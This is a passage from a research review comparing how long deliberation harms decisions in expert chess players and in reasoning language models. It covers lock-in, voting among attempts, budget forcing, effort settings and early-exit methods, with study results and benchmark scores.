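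Keeping the model's attention on relevant information, as the sample students did in the grades task, also helps. Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to do this by rewarding it for picking out useful information. Its average score with misleading passages was 24.6 before training, 31.5 after training that rewarded only the outcome, and 33.4 with the additional reward, so most of the gain came from ordinary training on material with distractions.

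Stopping sooner helps much less with lock-in. If the first idea is wrong, an early stop returns the wrong answer with less compute. On factual questions, it may keep the model at "I don't know", which is better than a false answer but still leaves the user without the right one. Hiremath and Hiremath propose a rule that stops when a model's confidence exceeds an independent estimate of its accuracy by a set margin. But the rule then returns the answer that triggered the stop. It would make more sense to start again or look something up at that point.

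A fresh attempt can escape lock-in because it doesn't contain the earlier mistake. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a hypothesis that long answers are often wrong because the model started badly and couldn't recover. It also describes a method that takes a vote among separate attempts, weighted by trace length. Whether voting helps depends on how often attempts start badly. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt independently locks onto the wrong one 30% of the time. A majority vote among five attempts is wrong 16% of the time. If each attempt goes wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 68%.

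Repeated attempts can also reveal that a model lacks the answer. When Zhao and colleagues took a vote among 15 attempts, wrong answers became less common in all five models they tested. But on SimpleQA, about three-quarters of the errors that GPT-5 mini avoided this way became refusals, and the rest became correct answers.

If a model doesn't know a fact, it needs outside information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions that require finding obscure facts. With a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

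A model that gives up too soon needs almost the opposite of an early stop. Qwen3-8B became more accurate after training that taught it to finish promising lines of thought. The same persistence could make a fixated model worse, because it already stays with a bad line for too long. Running the question again from scratch is one practical way to tell lock-in from a missing fact. If the answers disagree, at least some attempts started badly, and more attempts or a check may find the right answer. If they all agree, the answer may be right, or the model may have learned a mistake so well that only an outside source can correct it.

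## Do the human findings predict the model failures?

Chess research would be a useful guide to reasoning models if it showed in advance where they are likely to fail. The argument that it does so runs as follows:

1. Experts decide worse after thinking for an unusually long time.
2. Reasoning models do too.
3. The same causes produce both failures.
4. Findings about people therefore forecast how models fail, and remedies that help people should help models.

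Using the human findings to predict model failures depends mostly on the claim that human and model errors share causes. If grandmasters and models go wrong for unrelated reasons, a finding about one needn't hold for the other.

Longer deliberation correlates with worse decisions in both experts and models. But grandmasters also play worse when they are short of time, and more thinking usually raises a model's average accuracy. Long deliberation is usually a sign that the expert or model is already having trouble, and only sometimes the cause of it.

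### The same problems, attempted by people and by models

Outside chess, the correlation in people can have the opposite sign. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared attempts by people and six open reasoning models, including R1, on the same problems. The main test used 400 visual puzzles called ARC tasks. The solver sees pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Wang measured the time people took and the number of tokens in the models' traces.

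When different people attempted the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones. The pattern reversed when different models attempted the same puzzle, with failed attempts having longer traces than successful ones. The ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for the models as for the people.

Results on questions that test intuitive reasoning were in the same direction, although the human difference was too small to be certain. Results were less clear on problems about relations (if A is above B and B is above C, is A above C?). Successful attempts were longer than failed ones for people. The same was true for models when Wang analyzed them separately from people, but the models' result reversed when Wang analyzed both groups together. Each model made only five to eight errors on these problems, so neither result for the models is reliable.

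The human result arose partly because some people gave up on the grid puzzles. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. Adjusting for the number of edits roughly halved the link between time and success. A volunteer loses little by quitting, but a grandmaster who stops working on a difficult position may lose the game. R1's training reward did not penalize token use, so it gave the model no incentive to quit early either. That may be why the models resemble professional chess players more than these volunteers.

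Whether longer thinking goes with worse decisions in people seems to depend on how easily they can quit and what they lose by quitting, so the pattern isn't general.

Wang had only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the comparison is between different models. Wang adjusted for each model's usual trace length, but a puzzle could still be unusually hard for one model, making its trace both long and wrong. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by using repeated attempts by the same model, and their results agree with Wang's for most models.

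### Six tasks on which thinking hurts people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether the human findings predict model failures, using six tasks on which psychologists had found that people did worse when they deliberated or put their thoughts into words. The psychologists had compared people under different instructions, so their experiments are better evidence than chess records that deliberation caused the worse performance, though the participants weren't experts at the tasks.

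Liu and colleagues adapted the tasks for models and ran them with and without step-by-step reasoning. All the models except o1-preview, an early reasoning model, were ordinary language models of the time, which reasoned step by step only when prompted to.

| Task | Effect of reasoning on models | Example, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits a hidden pattern | Mostly harmful | GPT-4o: 87.5% → 64.4% right |
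| Recognizing a face | Harmful | GPT-4o: 64.0% → 51.2% right |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Harmful | GPT-4o: 2.9 → 12.5 rounds needed |
| Spotting a logical contradiction | Mixed, with some large gains | GPT-4o: 53.2% → 93.9% right |
| Judging when water will reach the rim of a tilted cup | No clear effect | GPT-4o: 38% → 40% right |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | Mostly helpful | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 50% → 62% right |

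In the first task, the model received 15 strings that followed a hidden set of rules and had to determine whether a new string followed them too. The study's headline loss of 36 points compares o1-preview's 57.7% with GPT-4o's 94.0% without reasoning, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with reasoning than without it.

The task with exceptions shows most clearly how reasoning can do harm. A model had to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess, and could go through the list up to 15 times. One feature predicted the right group for eight of the ten vehicles, and each vehicle had a unique license plate. GPT-4o usually got the whole list right by the second or third round without reasoning, but with reasoning it stayed at about eight out of ten, apparently because it kept relying on that one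 feature. People who try to explain the groups to themselves make the same mistake. When Liu and colleagues strongly directed the model to match license plates, it did as well with reasoning as without it.

"Mind Your Step (by Step)" attributes the three wrong predictions to differences between people and models. The people who struggled with contradictions had no training in logic, whereas models have seen a great deal of it. People judge the tilted cups better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words, but models probably lack the physical intuition that such reasoning disrupts. In the apartment study, people saw 48 statements for four seconds each and couldn't remember them all. A model has every statement in its context and can add up the advantages and drawbacks.

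The simple forecast, that thinking hurts models wherever it hurts people, was therefore right on only three of the six tasks. A better forecast is that thinking hurts models when the reason it hurts people also applies to models. This fits the results fairly well, but Liu and colleagues presented it alongside those results, so it still needs a test on new tasks. They also acknowledge that adapting the other three tasks for models may have removed whatever made them hard.

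Even the simple forecast helps find tasks where step-by-step reasoning hurts models. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without such reasoning. No sample had as large an average drop in performance as their six tasks.

A newer test, *SyntaxBench* (2026), suggests that the weakness with letter patterns hasn't disappeared. Turning on reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at testing for palindromes but made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on similar tasks. Both studies compare some reasoning with none, so they help in deciding whether a model should reason at all. They are less relevant to Kotov's player, whose trouble comes after half an hour of calculation.

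### Whether people and models find the same problems laborious

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda et al., 2025) compared human response times with the length of R1's traces. Arithmetic took the least effort for both humans and R1, and ARC puzzles took the most, according to MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research, where the research team works.

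Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that trace length and the time people take have a correlation of 0.97 across the seven kinds of task and 0.57 on average within a task. The 0.97 is based on only seven averages. The 0.57 means that trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in how long people take on problems of the same kind.

Question length could explain why the time people take correlates with the number of tokens models use, since longer questions take people longer to read and give models more text to discuss. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this on problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Human times and model tokens were still correlated after controlling for question length, very clearly for GPT-OSS-120B.

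The interpretation is more controversial. According to Hu and Wang, Vankov and colleagues found that changing GPT-OSS-120B's effort setting hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that the model wrote long traces even for "2 + 2". They suspect that trace length largely reflects learned wordiness. Dujmović argues, comparing a bird with a car, that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues reply that they claim effort follows a problem's demands similarly in both systems, not that both take similar steps.

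That narrower claim is plausible, but it does little to support the argument from chess. Anything that works step by step needs more steps to add three numbers than to add two, so people and models can both take longer without sharing any weakness. In Wang's data, the grid puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer model traces, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. But long attempts were more often successful for people and more often failures for models. Human response times can therefore help predict where a model will write a lot, but not whether the extra writing will help.

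Models sometimes even spend more effort on easier tasks. The Decoder describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to do a harder task that combined several operations.

### Whether stronger models time their thinking better

Stronger chess players match their thinking time more closely to the benefit of calculating. Hu and Wang found a possible parallel in arithmetic. Having to carry a digit makes people take longer on sums written in numerals, but not clearly longer on sums written in words. GPT-OSS-120B's trace lengths followed the same pattern, and those of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B followed it less closely.

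*OckBench* (2025), which measures how many tokens models use to answer problems, found that larger models in the Qwen3.5 family were more accurate and used up to 4.4 times fewer tokens. OpenAI's models generally used more tokens on harder problems, but on problems they rarely solved, their token use was erratic and often very high. The ability to stop at the right time would matter most on these problems, because the extra tokens seldom lead to a right answer.

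These results only weakly support the idea that stronger models time their thinking better, because a model can write less on every problem without choosing well which problems deserve more thought. To match the chess study by Russek and colleagues most closely, a study would measure how much each problem gains from further reasoning and check whether stronger models write more where the gain is larger. GPT-OSS-120B is also an exception to the parallel, since it stopped abruptly more often than GPT-OSS-20B after a message to hurry.

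### How wrong reasoning looks in people and in models

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models reason. They recorded 1,346 sessions of people thinking aloud while solving problems from a set of 30, and collected 450 traces from 15 open models on the same problems. They then used another language model, GPT-4.1, to mark where each of 28 elements of reasoning appeared, such as checking a step, breaking a problem into parts or judging one's own knowledge.

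Nearly all the elements appeared in both human and model reasoning. But when people went wrong, their reasoning became incoherent and they commented more on what they did or didn't know, while models' traces stayed coherent even when they were wrong. A coach listening to a chess player think aloud might therefore notice trouble that someone reading a model's trace would miss.

Model traces do contain some warning signs. Wang found that failed traces on the grid puzzles contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of similar length. On the relational problems, failed traces contained more repetition. A program that counts repeated phrases might therefore detect a failure that isn't apparent from the argument itself.

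Li and colleagues also found that models most often started building a solution before setting out the problem. Successful reasoning in both groups began with identifying the relevant features and constraints. This resembles the old advice to survey a chess position before calculating. The comparison didn't include R1, whose traces usually begin by restating the goal, so the habit may vary between models.

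### Listing the alternatives first

Li and colleagues then wrote instructions based on the pattern in successful traces. For dilemmas, they told the model to identify the conflict, list possible ways to resolve it, and work out what follows from each. This is close to Kotov's advice to list the candidate moves and then analyze them.

In the strongest models, the instructions raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on dilemmas and by 9.7 points on loosely defined problems in general. The instructions made weaker models less accurate. Following the procedure may use up a weak model's limited ability, though Li and colleagues' results don't establish the reason.

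Dilemmas have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 measured "accuracy" by judging each response against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It may rate a response higher for a well-organized list of alternatives, even if the final choice is no better. The instructions also included more than a list, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to Kotov's idea.

A list of alternatives can even mislead a model. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied multiple-choice questions about what other people believe or intend. Models often picked an option and then looked for reasons to justify it. They chose wrong options less often when they had to reason to a conclusion before comparing it with the options.

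The two findings are compatible because the test's designers wrote the options in these questions, whereas Kotov's player chooses which moves to list and then analyzes each one. A list probably helps if it widens the search and does harm if it offers the model a conclusion to defend.

### Candidates and revisits in small chess models

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to Kotov's own setting in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained small models from scratch on human games from Lichess, then on examples of reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles with one best move at each step. The models reasoned entirely in chess moves.

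Each trace consisted of several possible continuations of the game, so the researchers could rebuild it as a tree, much like Kotov's tree of analysis. The tree showed which first moves the model considered, how far it followed each one and how often it returned to lines it had already explored. The researchers used Stockfish to rank the moves.

As two models with 20 million and 50 million parameters went through reinforcement learning, their trees became broader but not deeper. Their candidate moves improved, and the models more often played the best candidate they had considered. They also returned more often to earlier lines.

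Training therefore made these models less likely to do what the player in Kotov's story does, which is to drop the moves he has analyzed and play something worse. The rise in revisits also counts against Kotov's rule that a player should analyze each candidate only once. It shows that a model can choose better while revisiting candidates more often, but it isn't strong evidence that revisiting helps, because candidate quality and revisits changed together during training.

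Shen and colleagues didn't report how much the models analyzed the chosen move compared with the rejected ones. A model could play its best candidate and still have examined that move least. This would be fairly simple to measure with the same trees, by counting the continuations below each candidate and comparing long traces with short ones.

On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes brought up a correct move that the model had hardly considered before, but at other times it strengthened the model's existing preference for a wrong move. The models also still struggled to find solutions that required looking more than five moves ahead, which limits the benefit of considering more candidate moves.

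This work appears to be unusual. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classified 84 recent chess studies of people, chess engines and language models. Most focused on judging positions and choosing moves. Far fewer covered explicit planning, or how a player or model monitors its own reasoning and decides whether to continue.

### Which causes could be the same

Failed attempts left in a model's trace can make its later reasoning worse. The decline may look like that of a tired player, but models don't tire, so the model needs a cleaner context rather than the rest that would help the player.

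Time pressure affects a model only when text mentions it, as with the requests to hurry that made some models stop almost at once. Human findings about time pressure are therefore more likely to apply to a model that is told its remaining budget than to one that isn't.

People also have trouble remembering long calculations. A player may go through the same line again because they have forgotten the position at the end of it. A model's earlier analysis remains available, at least while it fits in the context, so forgetting is a poor explanation for why a model repeats itself.

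People and models may differ most in how they learn to stop deliberating. Chess players who spend longer on one move have less time for later ones, whereas R1's training reward did not penalize extra checking or wrong guesses. Those incentives could explain both excessive checking and unsupported guesses without the model sharing any human weakness. Guan and colleagues reduced made-up answers by changing the training, which supports this explanation.

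Hu and Wang also think models learn during training how much effort to spend on each problem. They found a nearly identical match with human response times at low, medium and high effort. But the effort setting barely changed trace length on arithmetic and had only modest effects elsewhere, so their experiment can't show whether much longer thinking would improve or worsen the match.

The best evidence for a shared cause is that people and models both tend to err toward rules that are too simple. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) searched for short computer programs that reproduced wrong answers to ARC puzzles. For both people and models, these programs tended to be shorter than the programs for correct answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, the difference was 11.9%.

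This fits the vehicle task, where people and models held on to a simple rule despite its exceptions. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found that extended reasoning moved language models toward the strategies people use to draw conclusions from incomplete information. Neither study shows that longer thought made these shared tendencies more harmful, but they make a common cause in people and models more plausible here than for fatigue or a faded memory.

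### Whether models learned the failure from human writing

A defender of the chess comparison can reply that a model can fail in the same ways people do even without the same causes, because it learned from text in which people run out of time, panic and give up.

Language models pick up some human patterns of error. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* used the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which a person chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. People and several older language models did better when the rule described a realistic situation than when it was arbitrary. These models were not specially trained to reason at length, so the pattern probably came from their training text. Anthropic's experiment with the "desperate" pattern suggests that learning from text can also affect how a model behaves after repeated failure.

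But writing human-like text does not seem to be enough to make a model allocate effort as people do. Hu and Wang cite an experiment with distillation, in which a model learns by imitating another model's traces. The distilled models still wrote long traces, but their correlation with human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. Distilled models are usually smaller, which may explain part of the gap.

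*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that training on R1's traces improved other models more than training on simpler kinds of explanation, even though people rated R1's traces the hardest to understand and predict. The features that make a trace useful to a model may therefore differ from those that make it resemble human thinking, which is another reason for caution in predicting model failures from human findings.

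The reply is most convincing about particular endings. For example, human writing is an obvious source for R1's appeal to "the time I've spent". The reply is less helpful for predicting how often such endings occur, because later training can strengthen or weaken whatever the model learned from text.

Shen and colleagues' chess models offer a way to test whether the failure depends on training on written accounts of panic. These models reason without words, so they weren't trained on such accounts. If they also analyze two moves at length and then play a third they haven't examined, the failure can occur without that training. The test wouldn't remove all human influence, though, because the models learned from rapid and blitz games, which contain many hurried moves.

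### Six predictions

The verdicts below concern models and apply to each prediction as worded.

| Prediction from human players or experiments | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking hurts models on the tasks where it hurts people | Contradicted as a general rule | Liu and colleagues found clear harm on three of six tasks |
| At equal difficulty, longer attempts are more often wrong | Supported as a correlation | Feng and colleagues found this in most models; Wang found it on two of three tasks, but the opposite in people |
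| Stronger systems time their thinking better | Weakly supported | Larger models were briefer and more accurate in *OckBench*, but effort on the hardest problems was erratic |
| After long thought, the final choice is often the least analyzed | Untested | Individual traces show it, but Shen and colleagues measured the quality of the chosen move, not how much analysis it received |
| Listing candidates first improves the choice | Supported for strong models, contradicted for weak ones | Li and colleagues tested a list as part of a longer set of instructions |
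| Analyzing each candidate only once improves the choice | Contradicted, on limited evidence | Shen and colleagues saw revisits increase as the models' choices improved |

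## What limits on thinking do to decisions

Anyone running a reasoning model can limit its thinking in several ways. They can cut off its reasoning partway, state a token limit in the prompt, choose an effort setting, stop the model once its answer seems settled, or divide the token budget among several attempts. Two methods that save the same number of tokens can lead to very different answers, because one may remove unnecessary checking while the other removes work the answer depends on.

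### Ending a trace or prolonging it

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, a simple way to shorten or prolong a model's reasoning trace. To shorten a trace, the software inserts the marker that closes it, and the model has to answer from what it has written. To prolong one, the software blocks that marker and adds "Wait", which usually leads the model to check its work. In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

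Researchers tested longer thinking on s1-32B, a model they had trained on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. It solved 15 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME when it could stop thinking on its own. It solved 16 when software blocked two of its attempts to stop, and 17 at best. The gains flattened out at six blocks, and blocking too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

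The reported rise from 50% to 57% is a difference of two problems, which is very little evidence. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared two versions of their model whose AIME scores differed by one problem, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 percentage points.

Longer thinking alone didn't help, and adding "Wait" to prompt the model to reconsider helped a little at most. When the software twice blocked the model from ending its thinking and added nothing, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2% on MATH500 and from 57.6% to 55.1% on GPQA Diamond. When it added "Wait" each time, accuracy stayed at 93.0% on MATH500 and rose to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond.

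*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that the upward curves in such experiments come mainly from cutting the model's reasoning short. If a graph starts with traces cut off long before the model has finished, accuracy is bound to rise as the cuts come later. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results. For example, s1's performance rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth.

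A hard limit can still be useful if it is set high. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a limit of about 30,000 tokens raised scores by up to one point, because a model stuck in a loop could then give its best guess.

### What happens after many more "Waits"

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, pushed the same method much further. They used three models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on R1's output, and kept adding "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop. On GSM-8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose and then fell:

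| Average thinking tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 385 (the model stops by itself) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 | 87.3% |
| 15,980 | 70.3% |

The general pattern was the same for the other two models and on two harder mathematics tests. On MATH-500, for instance, the smallest model started at 83.2% accuracy, gained 1.5 points when its traces nearly doubled in length, and ended about five points below where it started.

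This is good evidence that forcing a small model to keep thinking can do serious harm. It is weaker evidence about larger models, which Ghosal and colleagues didn't test. When Zhou and colleagues forced R1-32B to use up to 16,000 tokens, its accuracy on AIME fell only about one point from its peak. The AIME problems were also much harder than those Ghosal and colleagues used, so the model had fewer right answers to lose.

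### Whether the early gain is an illusion

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a model of variance. It treats possible answers as points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with spread *m*, and the reward is another bell curve of width *r*, centered on the right answer. If *d* is the distance between the two centers, then

expected reward = [1 / √(2πs²)] · exp(−d² / 2s²), where s² = m² + r²

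A wider spread has two effects. It makes the model more likely to produce answers near the right one when its typical answer is wrong, but it also scatters more answers far away. The expected reward is highest when s² = d². With *r* set to 1, the formula gives:

| Spread of the model's answers (*m*) | Typical answer wrong (*d* = 3) | Typical answer right (*d* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.357 |
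| 1 | 0.030 | 0.282 |
| 2.8 | 0.081 | 0.134 |
| 6 | 0.058 | 0.066 |

In the middle column, the reward rises and then falls even though the model's typical answer never improves. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that more varied answers, not better reasoning, produce much of the apparent early gain from "Wait".

The formula fits the decline better than the gain. The smallest model initially got 82% of the GSM-8K problems right, so its typical answer was right on most of them, and on those problems a wider spread of answers can only lower accuracy. The gain of 5.1 points equals more than a quarter of the problems it had gotten wrong. Random scatter is very unlikely to correct that many, since an arithmetic answer has to be exactly right and there are many possible wrong numbers. Some of the early gain is probably real correction, like the recount of "raspberry".

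They also measured entropy, which is zero if a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers become more varied. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 3.0 as the traces grew, but the model was still right 78% of the time when entropy reached 3.0. Its wrong answers would have to be spread over more than a thousand alternatives per question to produce that much entropy. The measure therefore probably also reflects differences in how the model words its final response, which makes it weaker evidence of guessing.

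The same rise and fall would occur without randomness if the model quickly corrected its answers to some problems and slowly lost correct answers to others. Under either explanation, a user can't rely on repeated "Waits", because the best number depends on the model and the problem.

### Spending the same tokens on several attempts

A user can run several separate traces and take the most common answer instead of prolonging one trace. Ghosal and colleagues compared the two methods using the same number of tokens. On GSM-8K, 16,000 tokens are enough for about 40 of the smallest model's ordinary traces. Voting among separate traces raised the model's accuracy by 10.1 points over a single ordinary trace, to about 92%. Using the tokens to prolong one trace with "Wait" lowered accuracy by 11.8 points from the same baseline, to about 70%.

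More than half of that 22-point gap comes from the "Waits" making the results worse, which a user could avoid by letting the model stop. The 10-point gain over an ordinary trace is the fairer measure of what voting adds, and voting takes about 40 times as many tokens.

Muennighoff and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a longer trace is a better use of compute than a vote. But their main comparison was between s1-32B and votes among up to 64 answers from its base model, which hadn't been trained to reason at length. That comparison shows that a vote among weak attempts can't replace proper reasoning. When they combined 16 attempts by s1-32B itself, using a second model to guide the search, they got a better result than from a single longer trace. On 12 of the 30 problems, the longest single traces had exceeded the model's context window.

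The two studies are therefore compatible. A model should have enough tokens to finish one attempt, and any extra tokens usually help more when used for a new attempt. Voting still fails if most attempts contain the same mistake, and it needs answers that can be matched exactly, so it works better for numerical answers than for essays.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried resampling each answer until its trace was under a set length. This is much less practical, since getting under 3,500 tokens took an average of 655 tries. Accuracy fell as they allowed longer traces, and they suggest that the limit simply selected attempts that had started with a correct approach.

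### Telling a model how much it may write

Telling a model its limit in advance, so that it can plan around it instead of being cut off, worked poorly for s1-32B. The model couldn't count its own tokens, even after training meant to teach it, and stayed within a stated token limit in only two of five test runs. When the limit was a number of steps, it wrote either more, shorter steps or fewer, longer ones, so the total number of tokens hardly changed. General instructions to think for a short or a long time changed how much it wrote. But it scored no more than 40% on AIME with any stated limit, compared with 50% with no limit.

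Min and colleagues provide a broader comparison of ways to shorten reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over five tests of mathematics and science, and the share of tokens each method saved:

| Control | Qwen3-30B accuracy | Tokens saved | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | – | 58.0% | – |
| Prompt to skip the reasoning | 68.8% | 45% | 38.7% | 80% |
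| Word limit for the whole trace | 54.3% | 56% | 50.4% | 59% |
| Word limit for each step | 45.3% | 40% | 49.4% | 57% |
| Stop when forced answers agree | 23.2% | 91% | 35.1% | 82% |
| Stop at a confident forced answer | 81.3% | 22% | 57.9% | 22% |
| Stop when reasoning repeats and the answer is stable | 82.5% | 28% | 60.2% | 36% |

Word limits reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy more than skipping the reasoning altogether did. Skipping it saved fewer tokens than a word limit on the whole trace, so the model probably reasoned in its answer instead. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B used 80% more tokens when prompted to skip its reasoning, and its accuracy fell by half.

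Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 27 points under the word limit for the whole trace. Removing mainly the tokens that come after a model could have given its final answer would hardly have changed accuracy, so the limit must have removed a lot of necessary work as well.

### Effort settings in current models

Anthropic's current models have five effort levels: low, medium, high, extra high and maximum. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a lower level, the model still thinks about a hard problem, but less than at a higher one. The setting also affects how long answers are and how often the model uses tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the same five levels.

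A separate hard limit applies to the combined length of the thinking and the answer, whatever the effort level. Anthropic advises setting this limit high when effort is high, since a model that thinks at length may otherwise reach it before answering.

For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at high effort. That level provides most of the gain, while the gains above it are uneven, and maximum effort often adds only a little. Anthropic advises users to choose a higher level only if their own tests show an improvement. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, it warns more directly that maximum effort "can lead to overthinking" on some tasks that require little intelligence or a fixed output format.

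Anthropic's *Steering thinking* advises users whose model thinks too often to lower the effort level before trying instructions in the prompt. This advice is consistent with the poor results of stated word limits, although Anthropic doesn't publish a comparison of the two methods. The same effort level also produces different amounts of thinking in different models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so users have to test again when they change models.

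### Scores at each effort level

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes results for each level on its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* give these scores:

| Effort | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Minutes per task, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 43 | 52 | 6.6 |
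| High | 47 | 55 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 50 | 55 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 49 | 57 | 19.2 |

GPT-6 Astra gained 12 of its 14 points by the time it reached high effort. The last two points doubled the time per task.

Fable 5.1 scored one point lower at maximum effort than at extra high. This is weak evidence of harm, because on an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 65 at extra high and 66 at maximum, at $2.72 and $3.76 per task. The model used 11 times as many tokens at maximum effort as at low effort and scored eight points higher. The index also combines several kinds of test, some involving long work with tools, so a steady average could hide losses on simple questions.

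Larger drops occur on individual tests. ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like environments whose rules a model has to discover by acting in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups. When the model could carry forward only its own notes, it scored 35.2% without reasoning, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, it scored 96.7% without reasoning, 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort. The 17.7-point drop from no reasoning to low effort in the first set-up is far larger than the 1.3-point drop from high to maximum effort in the second, so on this test a little reasoning lowered scores more than a lot did.

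Developers' own tables only hint that more thinking can lower scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores at the highest available effort unless marked otherwise. The exceptions include a coding test at extra high effort and a test of paid freelance projects at high effort. Anthropic doesn't explain these exceptions. The reason may have been cost, time, or lower scores at maximum effort.

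None of these curves resembles the 17-point fall that Ghosal and colleagues found. Their models were much smaller, and their method was also different. Adding "Wait" makes a model continue when it would have stopped, whereas an effort setting changes how readily the model stops on its own.

### Stopping when the reasoning has settled

Early exit sets no fixed length and stops the model when there are signs that further thinking is unnecessary, but those signs have to be chosen carefully. In the comparison by Min and colleagues, stopping as soon as consecutive forced answers agreed reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 81.7% to 23.2%, and the model got none of the AIME problems from either year right. A model can give the same wrong answer several times in a row because it hasn't yet reached the step that would change its answer.

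The paper's own method, PUMA, uses a small add-on model to compare each new reasoning step with the previous one and flag steps that add nothing new. The software forces a trial answer only after a step is flagged. It stops the reasoning if the model is more than 98% confident in that answer and gives the same one at the next flagged step, without much loss of confidence. Otherwise the model continues.

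PUMA also has a fallback for traces that repeat themselves. If a trace has run for at least 50 steps and several repetitive steps occur in a row, PUMA looks up the trial answer with the highest model confidence so far. It ends the trace if that confidence was above 80%.

Frequent checks can use more tokens than they save, because each one requires a trial answer. The rule that stops at a confident answer saved 22% of Qwen3-30B's tokens overall, but on GPQA Diamond it made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B use about four times as many tokens as it would have without any control.

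### Training a model to have an answer ready

Cutting off a model's thinking would matter less if the model always had a reasonable answer ready. Ordinary training does little to encourage this, because the reward depends only on the final answer. Training could instead stop each practice attempt at a random point and base the reward on the answer the model gives then.

Drafting an answer early would trade some final accuracy for a usable answer if thinking is cut off. Suppose one method gives no usable answer after 2,000 tokens but is right 90% of the time after 8,000, while a second is right 60% of the time after 2,000 tokens and 80% after 8,000. Training that rewards only the finished answer favors the first method. If the cut-off is equally likely to come at either point, the second is better, averaging 70% against 45%. Early drafts could also make lock-in worse if the model then generates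 arguments for its draft instead of testing it.

Related methods address a different problem, which is controlling when a model stops thinking. Ghosal and colleagues describe L1, which uses reinforcement learning to control a trace's length precisely. Min and colleagues found that models can be trained to stop at the points PUMA had chosen. Neither result shows that a model would have a good answer if someone interrupted it earlier.

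### Choosing a limit in practice

A generous limit gives a model room to abandon a good answer. A tight limit cuts off necessary reasoning, and announcing one partway through can prompt a hasty guess, as when some models stopped almost at once after being asked to hurry. Both problems are easier to avoid if one limit guides the model and another protects the user's budget. An effort setting can guide the model, and a hard ceiling well above the usual trace length can protect the budget.

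It makes sense to set the effort at the start instead of sending warnings later, but the evidence for this is indirect. Requests to hurry in the middle of a trace did harm, but so did word limits stated at the start, and none of these studies compared announcing the same limit early and late. The safer advice is to use a setting the model was trained with instead of a word or token limit.

The length of a reasoning trace is, by itself, a poor reason to stop reasoning. Hu and colleagues cite work in which trace length reflected how closely a problem resembled the training data more than how much computation it needed. They also cite a study in which models wrote less once problems became hard enough, even with plenty of budget left. A short trace may therefore mean that the model stopped without solving the problem. A stable answer is a better reason to stop, provided the reasoning is no longer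 producing anything new.

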